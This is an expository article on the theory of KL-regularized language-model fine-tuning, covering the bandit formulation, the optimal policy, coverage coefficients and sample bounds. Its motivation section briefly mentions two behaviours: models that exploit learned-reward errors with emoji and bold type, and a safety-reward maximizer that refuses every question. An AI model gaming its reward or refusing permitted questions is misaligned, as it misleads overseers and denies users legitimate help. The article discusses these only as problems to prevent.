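# Coverage of the reference policy in the theory of KL-regularized language model fine-tuning

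## How is language model fine-tuning turned into a contextual bandit?

KL-regularized fine-tuning is a family of methods for improving a language model after pretraining. A developer starts from a model that has learned to predict text, scores its responses with a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The developer also penalizes the adjusted model for moving far from the original, which is called the reference policy. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, has this form, as does much of the newer training on mathematics and code, where a program checks the answers.

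Theorists want to know how much labelled data fine-tuning needs. Most of the bounds they have proved depend on coverage, meaning how much probability the reference policy already gives to good responses. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a few hundred attempts will almost certainly include a solution, and training can then make that solution common. If the chance is one in a trillion, no practical amount of sampling will produce one. To make this precise, theorists model training as a simpler mathematical object, the contextual bandit.

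### Prompts, responses and rewards

In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a reward for it. The next context does not depend on the learner's earlier actions. For a language model, the context is a prompt x and the action is a response y. Prompts come independently from a distribution μ, which many papers write as d0 or ρ. A policy π assigns each response a probability π(y|x) given the prompt, so a language model is a policy. The reward r(x,y) is a number, usually between 0 and 1.

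A contextual bandit is a much simpler form of reinforcement learning. In the full problem, actions can affect later states, so a learner must plan ahead. For example, a thermostat that switches on a heater changes the temperature it will measure a minute later. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists three simplifications in the standard language model setting: the response does not determine the next prompt, the reward applies to the whole response, and an episode lasts one step.

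A model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, justify treating the whole response as one action by arguing that nothing random happens between tokens except the model's own choices. The state after ten tokens is just the prompt plus those ten tokens. Treating whole responses as actions makes the set of actions enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, and a learner can try only a tiny fraction of them.

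### The regularized objective

Maximizing reward alone can produce a poor language model. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a "safety reward", whose maximizer tends to refuse every question. Another problem is that developers usually have only an estimate of the reward, and a policy trained hard against an estimate will exploit its errors. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention models that fill their responses with bold type and emoji because a learned reward gives such responses higher scores.

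The KL penalty is the usual remedy. For a given prompt, the divergence of a policy π from the reference policy π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where E_{y∼π} means the average over responses sampled from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The order of the arguments matters. The version above, with the trained policy first, is the reverse KL. Swapping them gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over responses from the reference policy instead. As Song and colleagues point out, a developer can therefore estimate the forward KL from old samples, whereas the reverse KL requires new samples from the policy in training.

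The two also punish different things. Reverse KL is infinite if π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces. Forward KL is infinite in the opposite case, when π drops a response that π_ref does produce. Reverse KL is the usual choice in fine-tuning, and the regularized objective is

J(π) = E_{x∼μ} [ E_{y∼π} r(x,y) − KL(π‖π_ref)/η ].

η is the inverse of the penalty strength, so a large η means weak regularization. Many papers write the penalty strength as β = 1/η, but Xiong and colleagues use η for the penalty strength itself.

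### The best policy, in closed form

The regularized objective has an exact maximizer, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the full derivation in β notation. Fix a prompt x and let

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(η r(x,y)),

the average of exp(η r) over reference responses. Now define a candidate policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(η r(x,y)) / Z(x).

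Its probabilities sum to one, because Z(x) is exactly the constant that makes them do so. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = (1/η)·[ log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + log Z(x) ]. Put this expression for r into the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

E_{y∼π} r(x,y) − KL(π‖π_ref)/η = (1/η)·log Z(x) − (1/η)·KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique regularized optimum. Averaged over prompts, the gap J(π*) − J(π̂) for any other policy π̂, called its regularized suboptimality, equals KL(π̂‖π*)/η.

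π* is the reference policy reweighted by a factor that depends only on reward, so two responses with equal reward keep their original proportions. A response with probability zero under the reference policy also has probability zero under π*, however high its reward.

For example, suppose the prompt is a mathematics question with one correct response, to which the reference policy gives probability 0.01. The reward is 1 for that response and 0 for all others. Before training, the odds of a correct response are 1 to 99. The optimal policy multiplies those odds by exp(η). At η = 5 they become about 148 to 99, a probability of about 0.60; at η = 10 the probability is about 0.995. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the general formulas for such all-or-nothing rewards, including the KL divergence required for each success rate.

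| η | Probability of the correct response under π* | KL from reference | Penalty (KL/η) | Value of the objective | Same probability if the penalty were forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 4.56 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The last column uses the forward-KL optimum, which *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) derives. In this optimum, π is proportional to π_ref/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. As η grows, the probability of the wrong responses falls only as 1/η under forward KL and is still about 0.10 at η = 10, whereas under reverse KL it falls exponentially.

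"Optimal" here refers to the regularized objective. A policy that always gives the correct response earns reward 1, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is log 100, about 4.6, so at η = 5 its objective value is only 0.08. That is 0.10 below the optimum, even though the optimal policy is wrong 40% of the time and earns 0.40 less plain reward. A theorem about regularized suboptimality therefore doesn't establish whether a model answers correctly unless η is large enough for the two goals to agree. How large depends on the reference policy. By Dymetman's formula, the optimal policy is right 90% of the time when η is about 2.2 if the reference policy is right half the time, 4.4 if it is right one time in ten, and 6.8 in the example above.

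### Ratings and comparisons

The learner does not know r and must estimate it from feedback. In the simplest version, each piece of feedback is a numerical label, such as a human rating from 1 to 5 or a 0 or 1 from a program that checks an answer. Theorists model this label as the true reward plus random noise.

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better. The standard model of such judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers y1 to y2 is

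P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ( r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct response would beat a wrong one only 73% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence. Very large differences in reward take a great many comparisons to tell apart, because the preferred response wins more than 99% of the time whether the gap is 5 or 6. This is why the bounds of Zhao, Ye and colleagues for comparisons contain a factor exp(B), where B is the largest possible reward.

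Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward, since adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a shift also leaves π* unchanged, because Z(x) absorbs it. A more restrictive assumption is that a single reward function underlies the preferences. A labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A does not fit the model.

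Much of the fine-tuning that the theory is meant to describe uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) repeatedly samples responses from the current model and slightly adjusts its parameters to favor responses with high estimated reward after subtracting the KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the logarithmic formula for r above to write the Bradley–Terry probabilities in terms of the policy, then fits the policy to a set of comparisons without a separate reward model.

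### Where the data come from, and how theorists count them

In the offline setting, the learner receives a fixed dataset and cannot collect more data. The prompts come from μ, and in most of the theory the responses come from π_ref. In the online setting, the learner chooses which policy generates the next responses and obtains new labels for them. Hybrid methods start with a fixed dataset and add to it. Xiong and colleagues cite Llama 2 as an example, where Meta started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept using them while collecting new ones.

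The word "online" has two meanings in this literature. Song and colleagues call PPO online because it samples new responses during training, even when its reward model comes from a fixed set of comparisons and no human labels the new responses. Xiong and colleagues reserve the word for training that collects new labels. Sampling without new labels lets a developer compute the KL penalty accurately, but it adds no information about the true reward.

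Sample complexity is the number of labelled responses or comparisons a learner needs to reach suboptimality ε. Theorists state it up to constant factors. An upper bound of O(1/ε²) means that some algorithm succeeds with at most a constant times 1/ε² samples, so halving ε multiplies the bound by four. A lower bound of Ω(1/ε²) means that every algorithm needs at least a constant times 1/ε² samples on some problem. When the two bounds match, theorists write Θ(1/ε²). A tilde over the letter means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. Much of the interest in KL regularization comes from results that replace 1/ε² with 1/ε for the regularized objective.

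Such a bound requires some restriction on the reward, because a completely arbitrary function on 10^470 responses cannot be learned from a sample. The learner therefore searches a known class R of candidate functions, and the theorems assume realizability, meaning that R contains the true reward. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption, as do most papers on the subject. Some results instead assume that a class of policies contains π*. Nobody can check either assumption for real language models, and a bound guarantees nothing when the assumption it relies on fails.

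The covering number N_R(ε) measures the size of the reward class R. It is the smallest number of functions such that every member of R lies within ε of one of them at every prompt and response. Sample bounds grow with the logarithm of this number. Suppose each reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, with weights of total size at most W. The covering number is then of order (1 + W/ε)^d, and its logarithm is roughly d·log(1 + W/ε). With 1,000 features, W = 1 and ε = 0.01, covering the class takes about 10^2000 functions, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 4,600.

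### What the bandit leaves out

Treating a whole response as one action gives the same KL penalty and the same optimal policy as treating each token as an action. By the chain rule for KL divergence, which *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) restates for this setting, the penalty on a response equals the expected sum of the penalties on its tokens. The match is no longer exact in training code that averages over tokens instead of summing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that the optimal probability of the next token is proportional to its reference probability times exp(ηQ), where Q is (1/η) times the logarithm of the average of exp(η r) over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. The bandit formulation hides the work of computing Q, since a model halfway through a proof cannot run through every possible ending.

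More seriously, a bandit cannot model conversations or agents. When a coding agent runs a command, the output becomes part of what it must respond to next, and an early mistake can make later success impossible. Modelling this requires several steps per episode, and coverage must then extend to the situations that a good policy would reach.

Most of the theorems also assume that the learner can compute the exact optimum for its estimated reward. Zhao, Ye and colleagues call this a planning oracle. Real training adjusts a neural network's parameters in small steps and may not reach that optimum. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model of three-token sequences, 27 in all, where a sequence earns reward if its first and last tokens match. The model could not represent the dependence between those two tokens. At η = 10 it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence, though the true optimum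 spreads over nine. A richer model that could represent the optimum also collapsed under gradient training when η was large. Such a small example proves little about large networks, but it shows that the trained policy can differ from the closed-form optimum even when data is plentiful.

Optimization can destroy a policy's initial coverage. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a one-prompt bandit in which the reference policy gives a reasonable probability to the best response but twice as much to a second-best response. Exact policy-gradient training, with no sampling noise, first shifts probability towards the second-best response. Expected reward rises throughout this phase, while the probability of the best response falls to order exp(−1/(4√ε)), where ε is the target suboptimality.

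## What does it mean for the reference policy to cover good responses?

A learner estimates rewards from responses that the reference policy wrote, and fine-tuning then produces a policy that writes different ones. Coverage coefficients limit how much worse the estimates can get in between. Suppose the learned reward has squared error e(x,y) at each prompt and response. Its average error under a new policy π is

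E_{y∼π}[ e(x,y) ] = E_{y∼π_ref}[ (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))·e(x,y) ],

since weighting by the ratio turns an average over one distribution into an average over the other. If the ratio never exceeds C, the error under π is at most C times the error on reference data. With C = 2 the estimate remains useful. With C = 10^6, a reward model whose average squared error on reference data is one in a million could be wrong by a full point on everything π writes.

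Theorists disagree about which policies this ratio has to be small for. Some drop the ratio and instead measure coverage through the class of candidate rewards or the number of samples needed to find a good response.

### Every policy, or only nearby ones

The most demanding coefficient is all-policy concentrability,

C_all = max over π in Π, x and y of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x),

where Π is a class of policies. Song and colleagues call a bound on it global coverage. If Π contains every policy, it contains one that always gives the reference policy's least likely response, so C_all is one divided by the smallest reference probability. That probability cannot exceed one divided by the number of responses. For responses of 100 tokens, C_all is therefore at least 10^470, and a sample bound proportional to it is useless.

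Song and colleagues also define a local version, which takes the same maximum only over policies whose KL divergence from π_ref, averaged over prompts, is at most some radius κ. The restriction makes sense because regularized training ends up within such a radius. The reference policy has zero penalty, so if a policy maximizes the regularized objective for some reward between 0 and R_max, its expected reward must exceed that of π_ref by at least its penalty. Its KL divergence is then at most η·R_max.

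A KL ball can still contain policies with very large probability ratios to the reference. If a policy raises a response's probability from 10^-6 to 0.095 and shrinks all the others in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 1, but the ratio is 95,000. Because the radius limits the average KL divergence over prompts, a policy can also match the reference on all but one prompt in a thousand and have a divergence of a thousand times the radius there. Song and colleagues note that the local coefficient is always finite but can be exponentially large. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise points out that the KL constraint determines which policies need coverage but does not bound their ratios.

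The ball also contains policies that promote rare wrong answers, so a small local coefficient requires the reference policy to cover those answers too. A learner with a faulty reward estimate might choose such a policy, so some theorems need this stronger condition.

### The regularized optimum alone

Single-policy concentrability considers only the policy that the learner is trying to find:

C* = max over x and y of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

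*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) defines 0/0 as zero here. This is harmless because any response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under π*.

With all-or-nothing rewards, C* has a simple formula. Let p be the reference policy's probability of a correct response. The normalizing constant is Z = p·e^η + (1 − p), and π* multiplies the probability of each correct response by e^η/Z. Hence, for one prompt,

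C* = e^η / (1 + p(e^η − 1)).

The denominator is greater than both 1 and p·e^η, so C* is below both e^η and 1/p. Its reciprocal is 1/C* = p + (1 − p)e^(−η), so C* is always within a factor of two of the smaller of these two bounds. For the mathematics question with p = 0.01, C* is about 60 at η = 5 and 99.6 at η = 10.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, informally interpret C* as the number of responses one must draw from π_ref to get a high reward by chance. This interpretation holds when η is well above log(1/p). When η is smaller, C* can be far below the number of draws needed. If p is 10^-12 and η is 5, C* is only 148, though a correct response would take a trillion draws on average. C* is small because the penalty keeps π* so close to π_ref that π* itself is correct only about once in seven billion attempts.

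The limit e^η extends to any bounded reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then Z is at least 1, so C* ≤ exp(η·R_max). Zhao, Ji and colleagues use this fact to explain why their lower bound covers only values of C* up to an exponential in η. Single-policy concentrability is therefore always finite under reverse KL with bounded rewards, but at η = 100 and R_max = 1 this upper bound is about 3 × 10^43.

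The same limit applies to a text written token by token, but it fails when an environment responds unpredictably, as Liu (2026) explains in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*. Liu proves a weaker bound, that an event with probability q under π* has probability at least e^(−aηH)·q^(1+bηH) under π_ref, where H is the effective number of steps and a and b are constants. The guaranteed coverage is therefore worse for events that are rarer under the optimal policy.

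Because C* is a maximum, a response that π* almost never gives can determine it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead use an average for each prompt, E_{y∼π*}[ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ]. Suppose a response with reference probability 0.01 earns reward 0.9, another with probability 10^-9 earns 1, and all others earn 0. At η = 20, the rarer response makes C* about 739, even though π* gives it less than once in a million samples, while the average is about 100.

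### Coverage through the reward class

A ratio of probabilities treats every response as unrelated to every other. Real reward models generalize: having seen many polite answers and many rude ones, a model can judge the politeness of an answer it has never seen. D² coverage takes this into account. For a class R of candidate rewards, let

D²(x,y) = max over g, h in R of (g(x,y) − h(x,y))² / E_{x'∼μ, y'∼π_ref}[ (g(x',y') − h(x',y'))² ].

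The numerator is the squared disagreement between two candidates at one prompt and response, and the denominator is their average squared disagreement on reference data. If D²(x,y) is small, any two candidates that agree on reference data also nearly agree at (x,y). Under realizability, the true reward is one of the candidates, so the squared error of an estimate at (x,y) is at most D²(x,y) times its average squared error on reference data. All-policy D² coverage is the largest value of D²(x,y). The single-policy version, D²_π*, averages D²(x,y) over prompts from μ and responses from π*.

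If R contains every possible function, what is learned about one prompt and response doesn't generalize to any other. Two functions in R can differ at a single pair (x,y) and agree everywhere else, which makes D²(x,y) equal to 1/(μ(x)·π_ref(y|x)). Unlike C*, this quantity depends on the prompt's probability μ(x), so it grows with the number of distinct prompts.

#### Leverage

Linear rewards are the main case in which D² can be small. Suppose r(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a vector of d known features and θ is a vector of unknown weights. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over reference data. For two candidates whose weights differ by v, the ratio in the definition is (vᵀφ)²/(vᵀΣv). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most

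φᵀΣ⁻¹φ,

and v = Σ⁻¹φ attains this value when the class allows weights to differ in that direction. Statisticians call this quantity leverage. It is large when a response has features in a combination that reference data rarely vary.

The average leverage over reference data is exactly d, because E[φᵀΣ⁻¹φ] is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, the d-by-d identity matrix. With 1,000 features the average is 1,000, whether there are a million possible responses or 10^470. The largest leverage can't be below the average, so D² is at least d. Zhao, Ye and colleagues note that some reference policy achieves D² of order d through G-optimal design, a statistical method that chooses data to minimize the largest leverage. This requires prompts that exercise all the features. At D² = 1,000, an average squared error of 10^-6 on reference data limits the error on every response to about 0.03.

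Pretrained models aren't designed to minimize leverage, so their D² may be far above d. One can estimate D² from the sample covariance of the features when rewards are linear, but for neural networks Zhao, Ji and colleagues point only to heuristic approximations.

An example by Zhao, Ji and colleagues shows how much D² and C* can differ. In a concrete version, the reward gives one point for a polite answer and one for a correct answer. The reference policy is polite but wrong nearly half the time, correct but rude nearly half the time, and both polite and correct once in a million attempts. At η ≈ 13.8, the optimal policy gives the combined answer half the time, so C* is 500,000. But the leverage of the combined answer is only about 4, and D²_π* is about 3. A learner that has worked out the values of politeness and correctness can add them to get the value of the combined answer. If politeness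 and correctness interact, the reward is not the sum of two parts, so realizability fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

### What comparisons can measure

The learner in this example sees numerical ratings. If it saw only comparisons, it would learn that the polite answer and the correct answer are equally good, but not whether either quality has any value. Rewards of 1 for each answer produce the same ties as rewards of 0 for each, but they imply very different rewards for the combined answer.

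Coverage for comparisons therefore depends on how features vary among responses to the same prompt. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define the feature covariance of a policy as

V(π) = E_{x∼μ, y∼π}[ (φ(x,y) − φ̄_π(x))(φ(x,y) − φ̄_π(x))ᵀ ],

where φ̄_π(x) is the average feature vector of π's responses to x. The coverage of a policy π' by π is the smallest C for which C·V(π) − V(π') has no negative eigenvalue. In other words, no weighted sum of the features varies more than C times as much under π' as under π. Zhao, Ye and colleagues make a similar change to D² for comparisons, subtracting a baseline for each prompt and replacing the mean square in the denominator with a variance.

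In the politeness example, the total score is 1 for both common answers and 2 for the rare one. The score's variance is about 10^-6 under the reference policy and 0.25 under the optimal policy, so the coverage coefficient is 250,000. If the reference policy instead gives the polite answer, the correct answer, and a fourth answer that is rude and wrong a third of the time each, with the combined answer still at one in a million, the coefficient drops to about 1.1. A learner can now work out what each quality is worth from comparisons with the bad answer. A policy that sometimes writes bad answers can therefore cover good ones better for learning from comparisons.

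Feature-covariance coverage never exceeds the largest ratio π'(y|x)/π(y|x). Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and measuring from any other point can only increase that average. The variance under π' is therefore at most the average squared distance, under π', from the mean under π. This distance is in turn at most the largest ratio times the variance under π. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) proves a comparable result for features built from the gradient of log π.

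Kim and colleagues also define a local version, the worst coverage of π* by any policy whose weights lie within distance r of the optimal weights. With features of length at most 1, this local coverage is at most e^(2r) and may be far smaller. As a policy approaches the optimum, r shrinks and the bound approaches 1.

### Finding a correct response by sampling

Being able to predict that an answer would earn a high reward doesn't produce the answer. In the politeness example, ratings of common answers are enough to identify the best one, but a developer who samples from the reference policy will wait a million attempts on average to see it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* measures this waiting time. Write p(x) for the reference policy's total probability of giving one of the highest-reward responses to x. Response coverage is

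C_base = E_{x∼μ}[ 1/p(x) ],

the expected number of draws needed to see an optimal response, averaged over prompts. It contains neither η nor a reward class. A thousand different correct proofs with probability 10^-5 each count together as p = 0.01. But a response with reward 0.99 counts for nothing if another response could earn 1, so the definition suits questions with checkable answers better than it suits essays.

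Response coverage determines the performance of best-of-N sampling, in which a developer draws N responses without any training and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward is perfect, the method fails only when none of the N responses is correct, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a single response is correct. At p = 0.01, it takes 100 draws on average to get a correct response, but 100 draws contain one only 63% of the time. A 99% chance requires about 459 draws. Huang, Block and colleagues show that with a learned reward model, drawing more responses can eventually make the result worse.

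For a mixture of prompts, the inequality (1 − p)^N ≤ 1/(pN) limits the average failure rate to C_base/N, so N = C_base/ε draws per prompt are enough to keep that rate below ε. The bound can be very loose. For the single question with p = 0.01, it gives 10,000 draws, when 459 are enough.

#### Why averages mislead

Suppose the reference policy solves 99% of prompts half the time and the other 1% once in a million attempts. Its mean success rate is about 0.495. Its response coverage is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,000, and almost all of that comes from the hard prompts. With twenty draws per prompt, the chance that at least one is correct, averaged over prompts, is about 99%, but raising it to 99.5% would take about 690,000 draws per prompt.

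Another model might solve every prompt once in 10,000 attempts. It has the same response coverage, but twenty draws would solve only 0.2% of the prompts. A model can therefore have high mean success despite some very hard prompts, or a large C_base despite many easy ones. C_base is infinite if the reference policy has no chance of solving some prompt that has positive probability under μ. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N and post-training to succeed. A coverage profile tracks how much remains uncovered at each sampling budget, which retains detail that a single average loses.

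Problem difficulty can also be very uneven in practice. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why average success on a set of problems often improves slowly with repeated sampling even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. The paper proves that the negative logarithm of average success after k attempts falls as k^(−b) exactly when the density of single-attempt success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The average of 1/p is then infinite whenever b is 1 or less. On a finite benchmark, C_base would be finite if every problem is solvable, but the few hardest problems would largely determine it.

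### Which coefficients bound which

The two versions of the politeness example show how much the coefficients can differ for the same reference policy. All values are approximate, with η ≈ 13.8.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Three answers | Fourth, bad answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-policy concentrability | Largest ratio to π_ref for any policy | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Local concentrability, radius η·R_max | Largest ratio within a KL ball | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
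| Single-policy concentrability (C*) | Largest ratio for π* | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| All-policy D² | Largest factor by which squared reward error can grow | 4 | 6 |
| Single-policy D² | The same factor, averaged over π* | 3 | 4.8 |
| Feature-covariance coverage of π* | Largest ratio of feature variances | 250,000 | 1.1 |
| Response coverage (C_base) | Average draws needed to see an optimal response | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

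C* is at most the local coefficient when the ball contains π*, and the local coefficient is at most C_all when Π contains every policy. D²_π* is at most D² because an average cannot exceed a maximum.

C* also limits D²_π*. The denominator of D²(x,y) includes the disagreement at (x,y) itself, weighted by μ(x)·π_ref(y|x), so D²(x,y) is at most 1/(μ(x)·π_ref(y|x)) for every reward class. Averaging over μ and π* cancels μ(x) and leaves the sum of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses, so D²_π* is at most C* times the number of prompts times the number of responses. Ji and colleagues show that the worst case reaches this order.

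Zhao, Ji and colleagues give an example in which D²_π* is much larger than C*. A version of it has 1,001 responses with unrelated rewards. The reference policy gives one worthless response 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other 1,000, half of which earn reward 1. At η ≈ 2.9, C* is 10 but D²_π* is about 5,300, because the learner must estimate a thousand separate rewards from rare samples. Together with the politeness example, this shows that neither coefficient bounds the other up to a constant factor. Zhao, Ye and colleagues observe that D² is not comparable to the local KL-ball coefficient either, since D² concerns reward functions and the KL-ball coefficient concerns policies.

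On a single prompt, C* is at most C_base, but over many prompts either can be larger. The largest ratio on a prompt x is at most 1/p(x), because the optimal responses alone contribute p(x) times their exponential weight to Z(x). Over many prompts, C* is the maximum of these ratios, while C_base is the average of 1/p(x). For the model that solves 99% of prompts half the time and the rest once in a million attempts, C_base is about 10,000 at every η, while C* is about 148 at η = 5 and 998,000 at η = 20.

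## How does KL regularization reduce the number of samples needed?

Early bounds for KL-regularized contextual bandits grew as 1/ε², the same rate as for learning without a penalty. Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved in 2024 that, up to logarithmic factors, about η/ε samples are enough once ε is small, provided the reference policy covers the reward class well. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), Ji, Zhao and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Tiapkin and colleagues with the first such rate, for a learner exploring an environment with several steps. The improvement comes from analyzing more carefully how errors in the reward estimate affect the policy.

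### The older argument

Suppose the learner fits an estimate r̂ of the reward and computes the best policy for it, π̂, which is proportional to π_ref·exp(η r̂). Let Δ = r̂ − r be the error, and let Ĵ be the regularized objective with r̂ in place of r. The regularized suboptimality of π̂ splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. Each of the other brackets contains the same policy twice, so the KL penalties cancel and only reward errors remain:

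J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ],

where the averages also run over prompts from μ.

Earlier analyses bounded these two terms separately, replacing each with the average of |Δ| under the same policy. If a policy gives every response at most C times its probability under π_ref, that average is at most C times the average of |Δ| on reference data. With n labelled responses, the average squared error on reference data is of order 1/n, so |Δ| averages about 1/√n. The suboptimality is then at most of order C/√n, and reducing it to ε takes about C²/ε² samples.

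One factor of C is easy to remove. The average of |Δ| under a policy is at most the square root of the average of Δ², and changing to reference data inside the square root multiplies the bound by √C instead of C. This reduces the number of samples needed to C/ε². The 1/ε² remains because the bound is proportional to the error itself, and statistical errors shrink only as 1/√n.

### Why the loss is quadratic in the error

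Bounding the two terms separately ignores the fact that π̂ and π* are close when Δ is small. To use it, consider the rewards r_t = r + tΔ, which move from the truth at t = 0 to the estimate at t = 1. Let π_t be the optimal policy for r_t and Z_t its normalizing constant. For a single prompt, substituting the formula for π_t into the objective gives

J(π_t) = (1/η)·log Z_t − t·E_{π_t}[Δ].

The derivative of (1/η)·log Z_t with respect to t is E_{π_t}[Δ]. The derivative of E_{π_t}[Δ] is η times the variance of Δ under π_t, because raising t shifts probability towards responses with larger Δ at a rate proportional to η. Two terms cancel, leaving dJ(π_t)/dt = −ηt·Var_{π_t}(Δ). Integrating from 0 to 1 and averaging over prompts gives

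J(π*) − J(π̂) = η·∫₀¹ t·E_{x∼μ}[ Var_{π_t}(Δ) ] dt ≤ (η/2)·max_t E_{π_t}[Δ²].

Zhao, Ye and colleagues use the mean value theorem instead of an integral. Their lemma states that for some policy π_t between π* and π̂, the regularized suboptimality is at most η·E_{π_t}[Δ²]. (The equality printed in the lemma omits a factor of t that the proof includes, but the inequality is correct.)

The KL penalty gives the objective curvature, which makes the loss quadratic in the reward error. Without the penalty, expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, and the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. If two responses have rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, an error of 0.02 can make an unregularized learner choose the wrong one every time. With the penalty at η = 5, the same error changes their relative odds by only about 10%. In general, an error Δ changes log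 odds by about ηΔ. Since J is flat at its maximum, a change of that size lowers J by about (ηΔ)²/η = ηΔ².

In the earlier mathematics question, the reference policy is correct with probability 0.01 and η = 5. If r̂ gives the correct response a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, the learned policy is correct 48% of the time instead of 60%.

| Error in the reward of the correct response | Regularized suboptimality | Bound from separate terms |
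|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0062 | 0.108 |
| 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.012 |

Reducing the error tenfold reduces the older bound tenfold and the true loss a hundredfold.

The older argument becomes loose only when it bounds the two terms separately. By the derivative above, E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] equals η times the integral of Var_{π_t}(Δ), so the difference is already quadratic in the error. At an error of 0.1, the difference is 0.012, about twice the true suboptimality. Taking the absolute value of each term removes the cancellation between them and raises the bound to 0.108.

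The quadratic bound is useful only when errors are small compared with 1/η. If |Δ| is at most δ everywhere, the suboptimality is at most 2δ and also at most ηδ²/2. The quadratic bound is smaller when δ is below 4/η. For larger errors, the penalty is too weak to keep the policy from following the mistaken estimate.

Later online algorithms use the same decomposition, including those in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026).

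### Two rounds of sampling

The lemma requires a small squared error under π_t, a policy between the learned one and the optimum. But the learner starts with responses from π_ref, which may rarely give the responses that π_t favors. Zhao, Ye and colleagues address this with an algorithm that collects labels twice:

1. Draw m prompts from μ, sample one response to each from π_ref, and obtain ratings.
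2. Fit a first estimate r̂₀ by least squares and compute the intermediate policy π̂₀, proportional to π_ref·exp(η r̂₀).
3. Draw n new prompts, sample one response to each from π̂₀, and obtain ratings.
4. Fit r̂ to all m + n ratings and output the corresponding policy π̂.

The first estimate, r̂₀, only needs to be within 1/η of r at every response that π_ref can produce. With rewards of constant size, least squares has an average squared error of order log N_R/m on reference data, where N_R is the covering number of the reward class. By the definition of D² coverage, the squared error at any one prompt and response is at most D² times this average. Choosing m of order η²D²·log N_R makes this error at most 1/η², which gives the required accuracy. The final estimate r̂ is also within 1/η of r, because its data include the first-stage ratings.

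This accuracy limits the density ratios. Every reward r_t between r and r̂ is within 1/η of r, so it is within 2/η of r̂₀. The weights exp(η r_t) and exp(η r̂₀) then differ by a factor of at most e². The normalizing constants are averages of these weights over reference responses, so they also differ by at most e². Together,

π_t(y|x)/π̂₀(y|x) ≤ e⁴ ≈ 55.

The lemma now gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ η·E_{π_t}[Δ²] ≤ e⁴·η·E_{π̂₀}[Δ²].

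The second-stage responses come from π̂₀ itself, so the last average is of order log N_R/n. Choosing n of order (η/ε)·log N_R brings the suboptimality down to order ε. Apart from constants and the factor log N_R, the total cost is

η²D² + η/ε.

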